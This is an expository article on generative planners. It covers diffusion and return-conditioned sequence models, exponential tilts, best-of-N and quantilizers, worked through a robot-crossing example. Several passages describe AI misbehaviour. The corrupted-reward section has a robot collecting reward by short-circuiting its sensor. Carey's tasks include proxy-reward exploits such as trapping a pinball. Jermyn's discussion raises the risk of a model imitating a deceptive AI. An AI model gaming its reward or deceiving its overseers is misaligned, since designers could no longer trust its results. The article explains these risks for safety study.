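# Objectives as Conditioning Signals and Guidance Terms in Generative Planners

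## Planners, generators and the places an objective can enter

A generative planner is a machine-learning system that plans by generating a whole course of action, much as an image generator produces a picture. It learns from recorded examples what behaviour normally looks like. A user gives it an objective, such as a place to reach or a reward to collect, and it generates behaviour that should meet that objective. Engineers build such planners for robot arms, walking robots and vehicles, and much the same mathematics applies to steering a language model toward text with a chosen property.

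Classical planning by computer is far older than generative planning and involves no notion of normal behaviour. A classical planner uses an explicit scoring function to score every candidate plan, and searches for the plan with the highest score. The two approaches can produce very different plans from the same data, as a small example shows.

### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot stands at one side of a room. The door is at the other side, with a table in between. The vocabulary for problems like this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting to collect reward, and Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, set out its standard parts. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, here its position and speed. An action is a motor command. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given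 the present state and action. The reward is a number that arrives at every step; in this room it is −1 for each second before the robot reaches the door. (Most treatments also include a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that come later. The crossing is short enough to ignore it.)

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a plan is a trajectory that the robot has not carried out yet. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so a five-second crossing has a return of −5. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come, which is −3 two seconds into that crossing.

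The robot learns from offline data rather than by trial and error. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes offline data as a fixed dataset of past experience that the learner cannot add to. The behaviour in such a dataset may be far from the best possible. Say that people have driven the robot across the room 1,000 times by remote control. On 700 drives they went wide around the left of the table, which took seven seconds. On 290 they went around the right, which took five. On the other ten they squeezed through the narrow gap by the wall, which took four. Nobody drove into the table, though a straight path would take three seconds if the table were not there.

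### Planning as search

Classical planning of this sort goes by the name of trajectory optimization. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, write it as a search for the sequence of actions a₀, …, a_T that makes the total reward as large as possible:

a* = argmax Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

To evaluate a candidate, the planner must predict where each action leads, which requires a model of the dynamics. An engineer can write that model by hand or fit it to data. The crudest search method, random shooting, draws many action sequences at random, predicts the outcome of each with the model, and keeps the best.

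Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, explains an advantage of this division of labour. The dynamics model contains nothing about reward, so the same model works for any task in the same setting. To send the robot to the window instead of the door, the user changes only the scoring function. A policy, a learned rule that maps states directly to actions, cannot be adapted this way as cleanly because it mixes knowledge of the room and knowledge of the goal in one network.

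The recipe often fails when the dynamics model is learned. Janner and Du's group observed that the resulting plans tend to look less like good trajectories than like adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a neural network. In the room example, no recording contains a collision with the table, so the data don't constrain what the model predicts there. If the model predicts that the robot glides through, the straight line gets a return of −3 and beats every real route. The argmax includes no penalty for plans unlike anything in the data. A stronger search makes the problem worse because it is better at finding places where the model's errors raise the predicted return.

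### Learning what is typical

A generator starts from examples rather than an objective. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as training a neural network to learn a probability distribution that approximates the unknown distribution behind a finite set of examples, then drawing new samples from it. For the robot, the result is a distribution p(τ) over crossings τ, in which about 70% go wide left, 29% go right and 1% go through the gap. This is the base distribution, the generator's output before anyone imposes an objective.

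Training needs a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the data's, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, this is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over samples from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. For a model that puts 70% on the left, 30% on the right and nothing on the gap, the divergence averaged over the real driving data is infinite, because the data contain ten crossings to which the model gives zero probability. Averaged over the model's own samples, it is only about 0.01 nats. Training uses the data-averaged version, which, as Lai and colleagues point out, forces the model to put some probability wherever the data have any. This preserves rare routes but gives weaker protection against the opposite error, because probability placed on routes nobody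 drove raises the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less for the real ones.

Two families of generator matter here. Autoregressive models, the family to which most language models belong, build a sample one piece at a time. Any joint probability factors into a chain of conditional ones,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

and the network learns to predict each piece, or token, from those before it. The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner describes, applies this to control. It cuts every number in a trajectory into discrete bins and strings states, actions and rewards into one long sequence, so that generating a plan works like generating a sentence. For the robot the sequence runs position, speed, motor command, reward, next position, and so on to the door. The fixed order is a nuisance for planning. Whether the robot's first turn should be left or right depends on where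 it has to end up, and a model that works from past to future produces the first turn before it produces the ending.

Diffusion models produce every time step of a plan at once. Janner and colleagues represent a plan as a two-dimensional array with one column for each time step, and stack the state and action within each column. During training, random noise of varying strength is added to a recorded trajectory, and the network learns to predict that noise. At the strongest setting, nothing of the trajectory remains. To generate a plan, the model starts with an array of pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) outlines one such step, in which the new array is a rescaled copy of the old one, plus a term that contains the score, plus a little fresh noise.

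The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the sample. It points in the direction that increases the density fastest. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes it as the local correction that guides samples from noise back toward data. For example, if the distance at which drivers on the right-hand route pass the table's corner is normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the score at distance x is (1.0 − x)/0.04. At 0.6 metres it equals 10 and points away from the table, and at 1.0 metre it is zero. In a real model, the score covers all entries of the array together and changes with the noise level. The early, noisy steps determine coarse features, such as which side of the table to pass, and the later steps smooth the steering.

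A learned base distribution can generate trajectories that are not in its training data. Janner and colleagues trained their planner, Diffuser, only on straight-line trajectories, and it generated V-shaped ones by joining pieces together. This ability, called stitching, is a large part of the appeal of learned base distributions. It also means that a plan can look typical at every point and still be infeasible, meaning that the environment's dynamics could not produce one of its states from the state before.

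### Base distribution times a factor

So far the generator only imitates. To make it pursue something, Janner and colleagues sample from a reweighted distribution of the form

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

where h(τ) is a non-negative factor that is larger for trajectories closer to the target, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to one. The factor can encode something already known (the robot starts here), an outcome to reach (it ends at the door), or a quantity to make large, such as the return. Because p holds the knowledge of the room and h holds the objective, one generator can serve many tasks, as one dynamics model could in classical planning.

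If h is 1 for crossings under six seconds and 0 for the rest, the wide left route disappears and the remaining probability keeps its old proportions, with 97% on the right route and 3% through the gap. A search would have returned the gap every time, or the line through the table if its model was faulty. The product form behaves differently because a route keeps some probability only if both p and h are nonzero for it. If p gives a route zero probability, no finite h can change that, so the three-second line through the table stays excluded however high its return. How well this protection holds depends on how accurately the network learned where p is zero.

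A planner can multiply its learned distribution by more than one factor. For robot locomotion, *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses one factor that grows with reward and another that is zero for any trajectory that breaks a constraint.

### Three places for the objective

The formula does not specify how to draw samples from the product. Existing systems introduce the objective as an input to the network, as a gradient during sampling, or as a test on finished samples.

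When the objective is an input, the programmer computes a label for each recorded crossing, for instance its return, and trains the network to generate crossings given their labels. Afterwards the user enters the label they want. This input is called a conditioning signal. Decision Transformer uses one in an autoregressive model, and *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) uses one in a diffusion planner. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of trajectories given label c is proportional to p(τ) times the probability of c given τ, so the method fits the product form with that probability as h. The programmer has to choose the kind of label before training, so a network trained with return labels has no input for "keep off the rug".

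With a gradient, the generator can train without any objective. A second network learns to predict the return of a plan, and at every denoising step the sampler asks in which direction a small change to the plan would raise that prediction, then shifts the plan a little that way. The shift is the guidance term, and the multiplier on it is the guidance scale. The reason that this should work is visible in the formula. The logarithm of p·h is log p + log h, so its gradient is the score, which the diffusion model already supplies, plus the gradient of log h. For a clean plan that is exact. For a half-noised plan the correct extra term involves an average over all the clean plans that it might still turn into, and Lai and colleagues note that this is generally intractable. Working systems use approximations. (Text has a further difficulty, because there is no such thing as a slightly shifted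 word. Methods for language models adjust the probabilities of the next token instead.)

A scorer leaves both training and sampling alone. In best-of-N, the planner draws N complete samples from the generator and keeps the one that the scoring function rates highest. It is random shooting again, except that the candidates come from a distribution of sensible crossings and not from random motor commands. The chances are easy to work out for the room, with travel time as the scoring function and the six-second condition for comparison:

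| Route | Time | Base distribution | Under 6 s | Best of 4 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide left | 7 s | 70% | 0% | 24% | about 0% |
| Right | 5 s | 29% | 97% | 72% | 37% |
| Gap by the wall | 4 s | 1% | 3% | 4% | 63% |
| Through the table | 3 s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 2.72 |

Best-of-N also has the product form. With four samples, h is about 0.34 for the left route, 2.5 for the right and 3.9 for the gap. The last row measures how far each method has moved the robot from the driving in its data, as a KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-N this divergence never exceeds log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For N = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.45. The difference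 can grow without limit as N increases, because the formula keeps rising but the divergence here cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, which it would reach if selection picked the 1% route every time.

Designers can combine these methods. The locomotion planner in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* applies reward gradients while it samples and then ranks the finished candidates. As part of a study that trained more than 6,000 models, Lu and colleagues tried all three methods in the same planner and found that the best choice depended on the task.

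All three let the user change the objective, by entering a different number, differentiating a different reward or swapping the scoring function. In a classical search, a new scoring function yields a new answer by definition, because the answer is whatever maximizes that function. A generator's output is not defined this way. The data contain 290 examples with a return of −5, ten with −4 and none with −3. If the user requests −3, the network will still output a plan, but its training does not determine which one. Modest requests also test whether a robot follows its input, because a target of −7 should make it take seven seconds rather than finish sooner. A system is retargetable if it pursues a different goal when only its goal input changes. For generative planners, this has to be tested by changing the target and checking whether the behaviour changes as requested.

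## The target distributions: thresholds, exponential tilts and quantilizers

Testing whether a planner follows its target requires knowing the correct output, which for a generator is a distribution over plans. Several methods reshape the base distribution to favour high returns, and they carry different risks.

To compare these target distributions, suppose a generator produces four plans with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The mean return is 0.75. A search for the highest return would always pick the last plan.

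### Keeping the best fraction

The simplest target is a threshold c on the return R(τ), like the six-second limit on the robot's crossings:

p(τ | R ≥ c) = p(τ) / P(R ≥ c) if R(τ) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here P(R ≥ c) is the base probability that a plan passes. With c = 2, two of the four plans pass, with a combined base probability of 20%. Dividing each one's base probability by 0.2 gives the return-2 plan 75% and the return-3 plan 25%, for a mean return of 2.25. The return-3 plan is still less likely because the threshold does not weight plans by how far their returns exceed c.

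Jessica Taylor reached the same distribution while working on the problem of powerful AI systems with badly specified goals. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system whose only task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, published in 2016, ranks the plans in a base distribution by a scoring function, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. If the base distribution describes what people normally do, the quantilizer is a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

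The cut-off may fall partway through a plan's probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the plan on the boundary whatever probability is left over. With q = 0.1, the return-3 plan gets 0.05/0.1, or 50%, and the return-2 plan gets the other 50%.

A threshold condition is therefore a quantilizer whose q is the base probability of passing, and "at least 2" is a 0.2-quantilizer. In practice, a user who sets q knows how selective the system is but not what return it will reach, and setting c instead fixes the minimum return but leaves the selectivity unknown. Raising c from 2 to 3 cuts q from 0.2 to 0.05. At c = 4 nothing passes, so q is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the request has no correct answer.

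### The exponential tilt

The other common target removes nothing. It multiplies each plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its return:

p_λ(τ) = p(τ) exp(λR(τ)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the tilt. At λ = 0 the tilted distribution equals the base distribution, and as λ grows it concentrates on the plans with the highest return. With λ = 1.5, each extra unit of return multiplies a plan's weight by about 4.5. The four plans then have probabilities of 5%, 14%, 32% and 48%, and the mean return is 2.23.

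The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the solution to a natural problem: get a high mean return without moving far from the base distribution. Take any distribution π over plans, and write E_π[R] for its mean return. Expanding the logarithm in the KL divergence between π and the tilted distribution gives

KL(π ‖ p_λ) = KL(π ‖ p) − λE_π[R] + log Z

and rearranging gives

E_π[R] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ p) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ p_λ)

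The left side is the mean return minus a penalty of 1/λ for every nat of distance from the base. On the right, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the left side is largest when π is the tilted distribution. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) use this identity to measure how far a learning system falls short of the tilt. They also note that the tilt is the idealized result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models.

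In the four-plan example with λ = 1.5, return minus penalty is 1.49 for the tilt, 1.18 for the threshold at 2, 1.00 for a search and 0.75 for the base distribution. The identity also implies that no distribution with a mean return of at least 2.23 is closer to the base than the tilt.

A tilt depends on the size of the returns, while a quantilizer depends only on their order. If the scoring function rated the rarest plan at 10 instead of 3, the 0.2-quantilizer would still choose it 25% of the time, but the tilt would choose it more than 99.99% of the time. Choosing it that often is reasonable if the score of 10 is correct, but bad if the scoring function is wrong.

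### Reward as the log-probability of "optimality"

A separate line of research, called control as inference, derives the tilt from Bayes' rule. The standard review is Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The approach adds an imaginary yes-or-no observation, called optimality, to every time step and assumes that the probability of a "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. The reward is then the log-probability of optimality. Since a probability cannot exceed one, rewards must be zero or negative, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that shifting any bounded reward down to meet this condition does not change the best policy.

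In the room with the table, a four-second crossing gets a "yes" at every step with probability e⁻⁴, and a five-second crossing with probability e⁻⁵. In general, a plan τ with return R(τ) gets a "yes" at every step with probability exp(R(τ)). By Bayes' rule, the distribution of plans given "yes" at every step is proportional to p(τ) exp(R(τ)), which is the tilt with λ = 1. Dividing the rewards by a temperature first gives other values of λ. This formulation is useful because it makes every technique for approximating conditional probabilities a candidate planning method.

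The equivalence is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose the robot can take a safe route, which always lasts seven seconds, or a shortcut over a freshly waxed floor. The shortcut takes four seconds if the wheels grip, which happens 10% of the time, and fourteen seconds otherwise, so it averages thirteen. The base distribution contains both choices equally often. Conditioning on optimality gives the safe route a weight of e⁻⁷ and the shortcut a weight of 0.1·e⁻⁴ + 0.9·e⁻¹⁴, so the chance of taking the shortcut is 67%. Conditioning changes the probability that the wheels grip as well as the choice of route. Among shortcut crossings that count as optimal, the wheels grip 99.96% of the time, although the probability on the real floor is still 10%.

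*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Levine handles random dynamics with variational inference, which searches for the best distribution within a restricted family. Here the dynamics keep their true probabilities and only the policy varies. The weights are then the exponentials of the average returns, e⁻⁷ and e⁻¹³, and the robot takes the shortcut 0.25% of the time.

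*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the deeper objection that exp(r) is not in any real sense the probability that an action is optimal. When an agent is unsure how its environment works, its beliefs about which action is best should depend on how much it has seen. The exponentiated reward leaves this out, and agents built on it can explore poorly even in simple problems. The KL-penalty derivation is therefore the safer justification for the tilt, because it doesn't require any claim about what is optimal and λ is explicitly a choice.

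### The quantilizer's guarantee

The argument for quantilizers rests on a short proof. Let cost(τ) be any quantity that is never negative, such as damage that the scoring function leaves out. A quantilizer Q gives each plan above the cut-off exactly 1/q times its base probability, gives the plan on the boundary at most that much, and gives the others nothing. Therefore

E_Q[cost] = Σ Q(τ) cost(τ) ≤ Σ (p(τ)/q) cost(τ) = (1/q) E_p[cost]

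A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected damage of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the damage function is unknown. They are reached only if all of the base distribution's expected damage comes from samples above the cut-off. If damage is unrelated to rank, the quantilizer causes the same expected damage as the base distribution.

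Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee of this kind. If a rule multiplies some plan's probability by more than 1/q, all the hidden cost could come from that plan. Under a cap of 1/q, a rule gets the highest expected return by multiplying the probabilities of the best plans by the full 1/q, which is what a quantilizer does. A rule that picks a plan with zero base probability has no guarantee, and Carey points out that this is true of many methods that look cautious. When actions are continuous, any single action has a base probability of zero, so a method that picks one action has no bound, even if it chose that action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour.

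Best-of-N can select a plan only if it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the plan's base probability. The expected cost of best-of-N is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

When the cut-off falls between plans, a quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), because every plan it keeps has the same probability ratio, 1/q. For best-of-N without ties, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that ranks below a given plan. That plan wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this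 formula is an upper bound when there are ties.

A quantilizer favors high-scoring plans more strongly than best-of-n sampling with the same cap. With a cap of 10, a 0.1-quantilizer picks plans at the 95th percentile on average, and its distribution is 2.30 nats from the base. Best-of-10 averages the 91st percentile, at 1.40 nats.

In the four-plan example, three of the methods reach almost the same mean return:

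| | Base | Return at least 2 | Tilt, λ = 1.5 | Best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0 | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Return 1 | 30% | 0% | 14% | 13% |
| Return 2 | 15% | 75% | 32% | 50% |
| Return 3 | 5% | 25% | 48% | 37% |
| Mean return | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1 | 5 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

The tilt stays closest to the base in KL, and the quantilizer has the smallest worst-case ratio. The two measures favor different distributions because KL is an average, which can stay modest even when one rare plan becomes almost ten times as likely. Suppose that the return-3 plan does hidden damage of 100 and the others do none. Expected damage is 5 under the base distribution, 25 under the quantilizer and 48 under the tilt. If the return-2 plan is the harmful one instead, expected damage is 15 under the base, 75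 under the quantilizer and 32 under the tilt. So the quantilizer isn't safer for every possible harm, but when nobody knows which plan is harmful, it has the advantage of a lower cap on how much any plan's probability can be multiplied.

### Unsafe base distributions and unknown costs

The guarantee limits how much a quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's rate of disastrous plans, so the bound on risk depends on that rate. If one plan in a million from the base distribution is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a disastrous plan with probability at most one in 10,000. If the base rate is one in a thousand, the bound rises to one in ten. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

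Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put the same bound in terms of error. If the scoring function overrates plans by at most c on average under a trusted distribution, then a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f overrates its own choices by at most c/f on average. A designer who can accept a risk of r would set f = c/r. They ask where the trusted distribution comes from, and how to estimate c or choose r. They also describe r as a knob that will seem to improve performance as the designer turns it up, while the risk rises until a failure that may be sudden. It seems to me that the designer can observe only the returns and not the bound.

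They also have reservations about systems that modify themselves or build successors, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. A related worry is that a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution and therefore unlikely. That argument holds only as far as the general bound does. If people delegate to powerful optimizers 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so every time.

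The proof also assumes that the hidden quantity can only be a cost. Carey drops this assumption. Suppose that half of all human plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, so that people do no net harm. A 0.5-quantilizer whose scoring function favours the harmful half causes a loss of 1,000 every time. Carey shows that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. When losses are bounded but benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

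Some assumption about the hidden part is unavoidable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any relation between observed and true reward is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one from the shower or the one from its ordinary work. They prove that every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is then at least half that of the worst policy. They also find that quantilizing can help when states with high reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

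Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In the first, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy was how far it leaned. The others were a car that had to climb out of a valley and a pinball game with an exploit that traps the ball. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate the best fraction q of a set of human recordings. On all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of the true objective than reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy. Only the hopping robot improved substantially over plain imitation, at q = 0.01, which is about 38 of its 3,835 recordings. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task where the theorem applied. The theorem describes an ideal quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks learned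 an approximation from limited samples.

### Repeated choices

A bound that holds for one choice can fail badly over many. Suppose a trader has a 10% chance of placing a certain aggressive order on any given day, independently of other days, and the order is harmless unless it is placed five days in a row. The trader would do that in one of every 100,000 five-day runs on average. If the order makes up the top 10% of actions by expected profit, a 0.1-quantilizer places it every day. This multiplies the order's probability by 10 on each day and the probability of a harmful five-day run by 100,000.

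If the total cost is the sum of each day's cost, the problem disappears, because the expected total is still at most ten times the base total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under an independence assumption about costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. Another remedy is to quantilize once over whole plans, so that the factor 1/q applies to the entire trajectory. Carey defines the choice this way for the simulated tasks. A planner that generates complete trajectories can do the same, but if it draws and filters a new plan at every step, the factors can multiply again.

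### Generative models as the base distribution

Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds little to gain from replacing the distribution of safe human actions, which nobody can write down, with a generative model trained on human behaviour. The proposal is to prompt a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, draw about 1/q answers, and keep the best. With one draw, the system is no more capable than a random good person, and as the number of draws grows, it returns answers that are increasingly improbable under the model. Such an answer may reflect what an exceptional biologist would do on an unusually good day, but it may also come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a biologist. Jermyn argues that whatever makes the system more capable than its base also makes it more dangerous.

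Jermyn also complains about the compute required. Choosing the best of 1,024 (2¹⁰) draws adds only ten bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of draws. A larger model might improve the answers with less compute.

A commenter on the post argues that Jermyn has chosen the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough, not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter also thinks that the statistical trade-off matters less than the chance that the training distribution is unsafe, and suggests training a second model on the filtered answers to avoid repeated sampling. The reply seems right as a defence of the theorem, but Jermyn's practical point still holds for any task that ordinary human answers rarely solve.

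Another commenter objects that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden harm of each action, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. The proof needs only the average harm to be finite. But without a limit, no number of harmless samples can establish that the average is small, because one unseen plan in a billion could be harmful enough to make it large.

A third suggestion applies to models whose training data include rewards. The user can quantilize such a model without repeated sampling by conditioning on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. The commenter would then feed the model's outputs back in as training data, so that what counts as a good result drifts upward from ordinary human performance. Jermyn grants that gradual drift may be less likely to jump to a deceptive AI than a direct request for superhuman work, but thinks a continuous path from a median human to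 a dangerous system is quite possible. The bound gives some support to that doubt. If each round trained only on the top 5% of the previous round's outputs, a rare plan could become twenty times as likely each round, or 8,000 times as likely after three.

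## How a return-conditioned sequence model plans

Decision Transformer's only control method is conditioning on a high return, the last suggestion in the debate over Jermyn's post. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) took the kind of network that language models use and trained it on recorded behaviour, with the return that followed each step as part of the input.

### From recorded data to an action

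Take the robot crossing the room, with a reward of −1 per second, and suppose that bumping a chair now costs an extra 2. One recorded drive goes around the right of the table in five seconds and bumps the chair during the second one, so its rewards are −1, −3, −1, −1 and −1. Before training, a program labels each step with its return-to-go: −7, −6, −3, −2, −1. Decision Transformer reads the drive as the sequence

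R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. The labels are returns-to-go and not rewards because the action has to depend on reward that is still to come. A model that reads from left to right would otherwise see only the rewards already collected.

Each item in the sequence is one token. The network turns it into a vector, using a separate linear layer for each kind of token (return-to-go, state and action), and adds a second vector that encodes the time step. The input covers only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used K = 20 for most robot tasks and 30 or 50 for Atari games. In the transformer, each token can draw information only from earlier tokens. At the position of the current state, the network therefore has the history, the return-to-go and the state, but not the action that the driver took, which it is trained to predict.

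Chen and colleagues found that predicting states or returns in addition to actions did not improve performance, so the standard model never generates a future state. It plans only in a weak sense, since it produces one action at a time and the target return is its only input about the future.

At run time, the user enters a target, the robot acts, and the program subtracts the reward received from the target. Suppose the user asks for −5 and someone has left a chair in the way:

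| Second | Target return-to-go | Action | Reward | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | Turn right | −1 | −5 − (−1) = −4 |
| 2 | −4 | Follow the table's edge, bump the chair | −3 | −4 − (−3) = −1 |
| 3 | −1 | Not determined by the data | | |

Without the bump, the third target would have been −3, the label on every recorded right-hand drive at that spot. The bump leaves the robot one second to reach a door that is three seconds away. The subtraction carries every shortfall forward, so a setback makes the remaining target harder to meet.

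### What perfect training yields

The people who drove the robot had a behaviour policy, β(a | s), which is the probability that they took action a in state s. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training loss is lowest when the network gives each action the share it has among recorded cases with the same state and the same return-to-go g. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite that share with Bayes' rule:

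π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed when the drivers took action a in state s, and P(g | s) is how often it followed from s across all their actions. For Decision Transformer, s includes the history as well as the current state.

Suppose that 29 of the 290 right-hand drives bumped the chair and returned −7, as did the 700 slow drives around the left. Then 72.9% of all drives returned −7. If the user requests −7, turning right has a probability of 0.29 × 0.10 / 0.729, or 4%, and turning left has a probability of 0.70 × 1 / 0.729, or 96%. If the user requests −5, turning right has a probability of 0.29 × 0.90 / 0.261, or 100%.

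The formula conditions on the return being equal to g, not at least g, so it doesn't maximize anything. It has the product form, with β as the base, so actions the drivers never took keep zero probability. In a deterministic environment, the ideal policy delivers exactly the requested return if some recorded trajectory from the same start achieved it. The policy can miss that return when outcomes depend on luck, which is the subject of *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), or when there is too little data.

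The formula also assumes that the network outputs probabilities. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer to minimize squared error, and the best output under that loss is the average of the matching actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) describes two equally long paths around an obstacle, where a network that outputs probabilities learns to choose each path half the time. A network that outputs the average steering angle would head for the obstacle.

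### From commands to RvS

Schmidhuber's report on upside-down reinforcement learning is one of the starting points of this line of work. Upside-down reinforcement learning maps rewards to actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions. Its inputs are commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past behaviour is a successful example of the command to earn the reward it earned in the time it took, so a single trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million training examples, one for each pair of start and end times. Schmidhuber also describes a command for "more than this reward", which the network learns from stretches labelled with, say, half of what they earned. This command is closer to the threshold condition than Decision Transformer's exact match is.

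*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) defines the ideal probability of taking an action under a command as the fraction of matching recorded stretches that began with that action. A stretch matches if it starts in the current state, lasts the commanded number of steps and earns the commanded return. In the paper's toy example, the right action depends on the time limit. One action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the next step gives −1, while another gives 1 and ends the episode. The second action therefore achieves a return of 1 in one step, and the first achieves it in two. Most commands in a realistic problem match no recorded stretch, so a neural network has to generalize from those that do.

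Srivastava and colleagues' agent collected its own data. It kept its best trajectories, set target returns between their mean return and one standard deviation above it, and trained on the results. The finished agent might not reliably achieve low target returns, because these appeared only early in training. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, negative rewards could push the remaining target return above anything achievable, so the researchers capped it.

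In the same year, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, connected the method to the exponential tilt. Their starting point was that a poor trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to get a poor return. If Z is the return, the tilted distribution over trajectories and returns factors as

p(τ, Z) exp(λZ) = p(τ | Z) · p(Z) exp(λZ)

The tilt depends only on the return Z, so trajectories with the same return keep their relative probabilities. A network can therefore learn p(τ | Z) by plain imitation, and all the improvement comes from drawing the target return from a distribution tilted towards higher returns. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the target into every layer of the network so that the network would not ignore it, but they reported that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

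Decision Transformer extended return conditioning to fixed datasets and gave the network the last K steps as context. In Atari games, cutting K to one lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data to continue.

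In *RvS* (short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) then tested whether the transformer was necessary. They trained an ordinary two-layer network to predict the action from the state and a desired outcome, which was either a state visited later or the average reward over the rest of the episode. The network was competitive with transformers and with value-based methods in every group of tasks they tried, though it did comparatively poorly on data from random behaviour. The choice of outcome made a large difference. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, a network conditioned on the goal location outperformed all the dynamic programming methods in the comparison. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) now covers goal and reward conditioning alongside the simpler method of imitating only the best trajectories.

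### Other ways to set the target

A user of Decision Transformer has to know what return to ask for. Three related models handle the target differently.

The Trajectory Transformer plans with beam search, without a target return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) trains the model to predict states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. Beam search, a method from language processing, extends several partial sequences at once and keeps only the best few, which are ordinarily the most probable. The planner still uses probability to propose each next step, but it ranks partial plans by the reward collected so far plus the predicted return-to-go. After one second in the room, a left turn has −1 collected and −6 predicted, and a right turn has −1 and −4, so the right turn stays in the beam. The robot carries out the first action and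 plans again.

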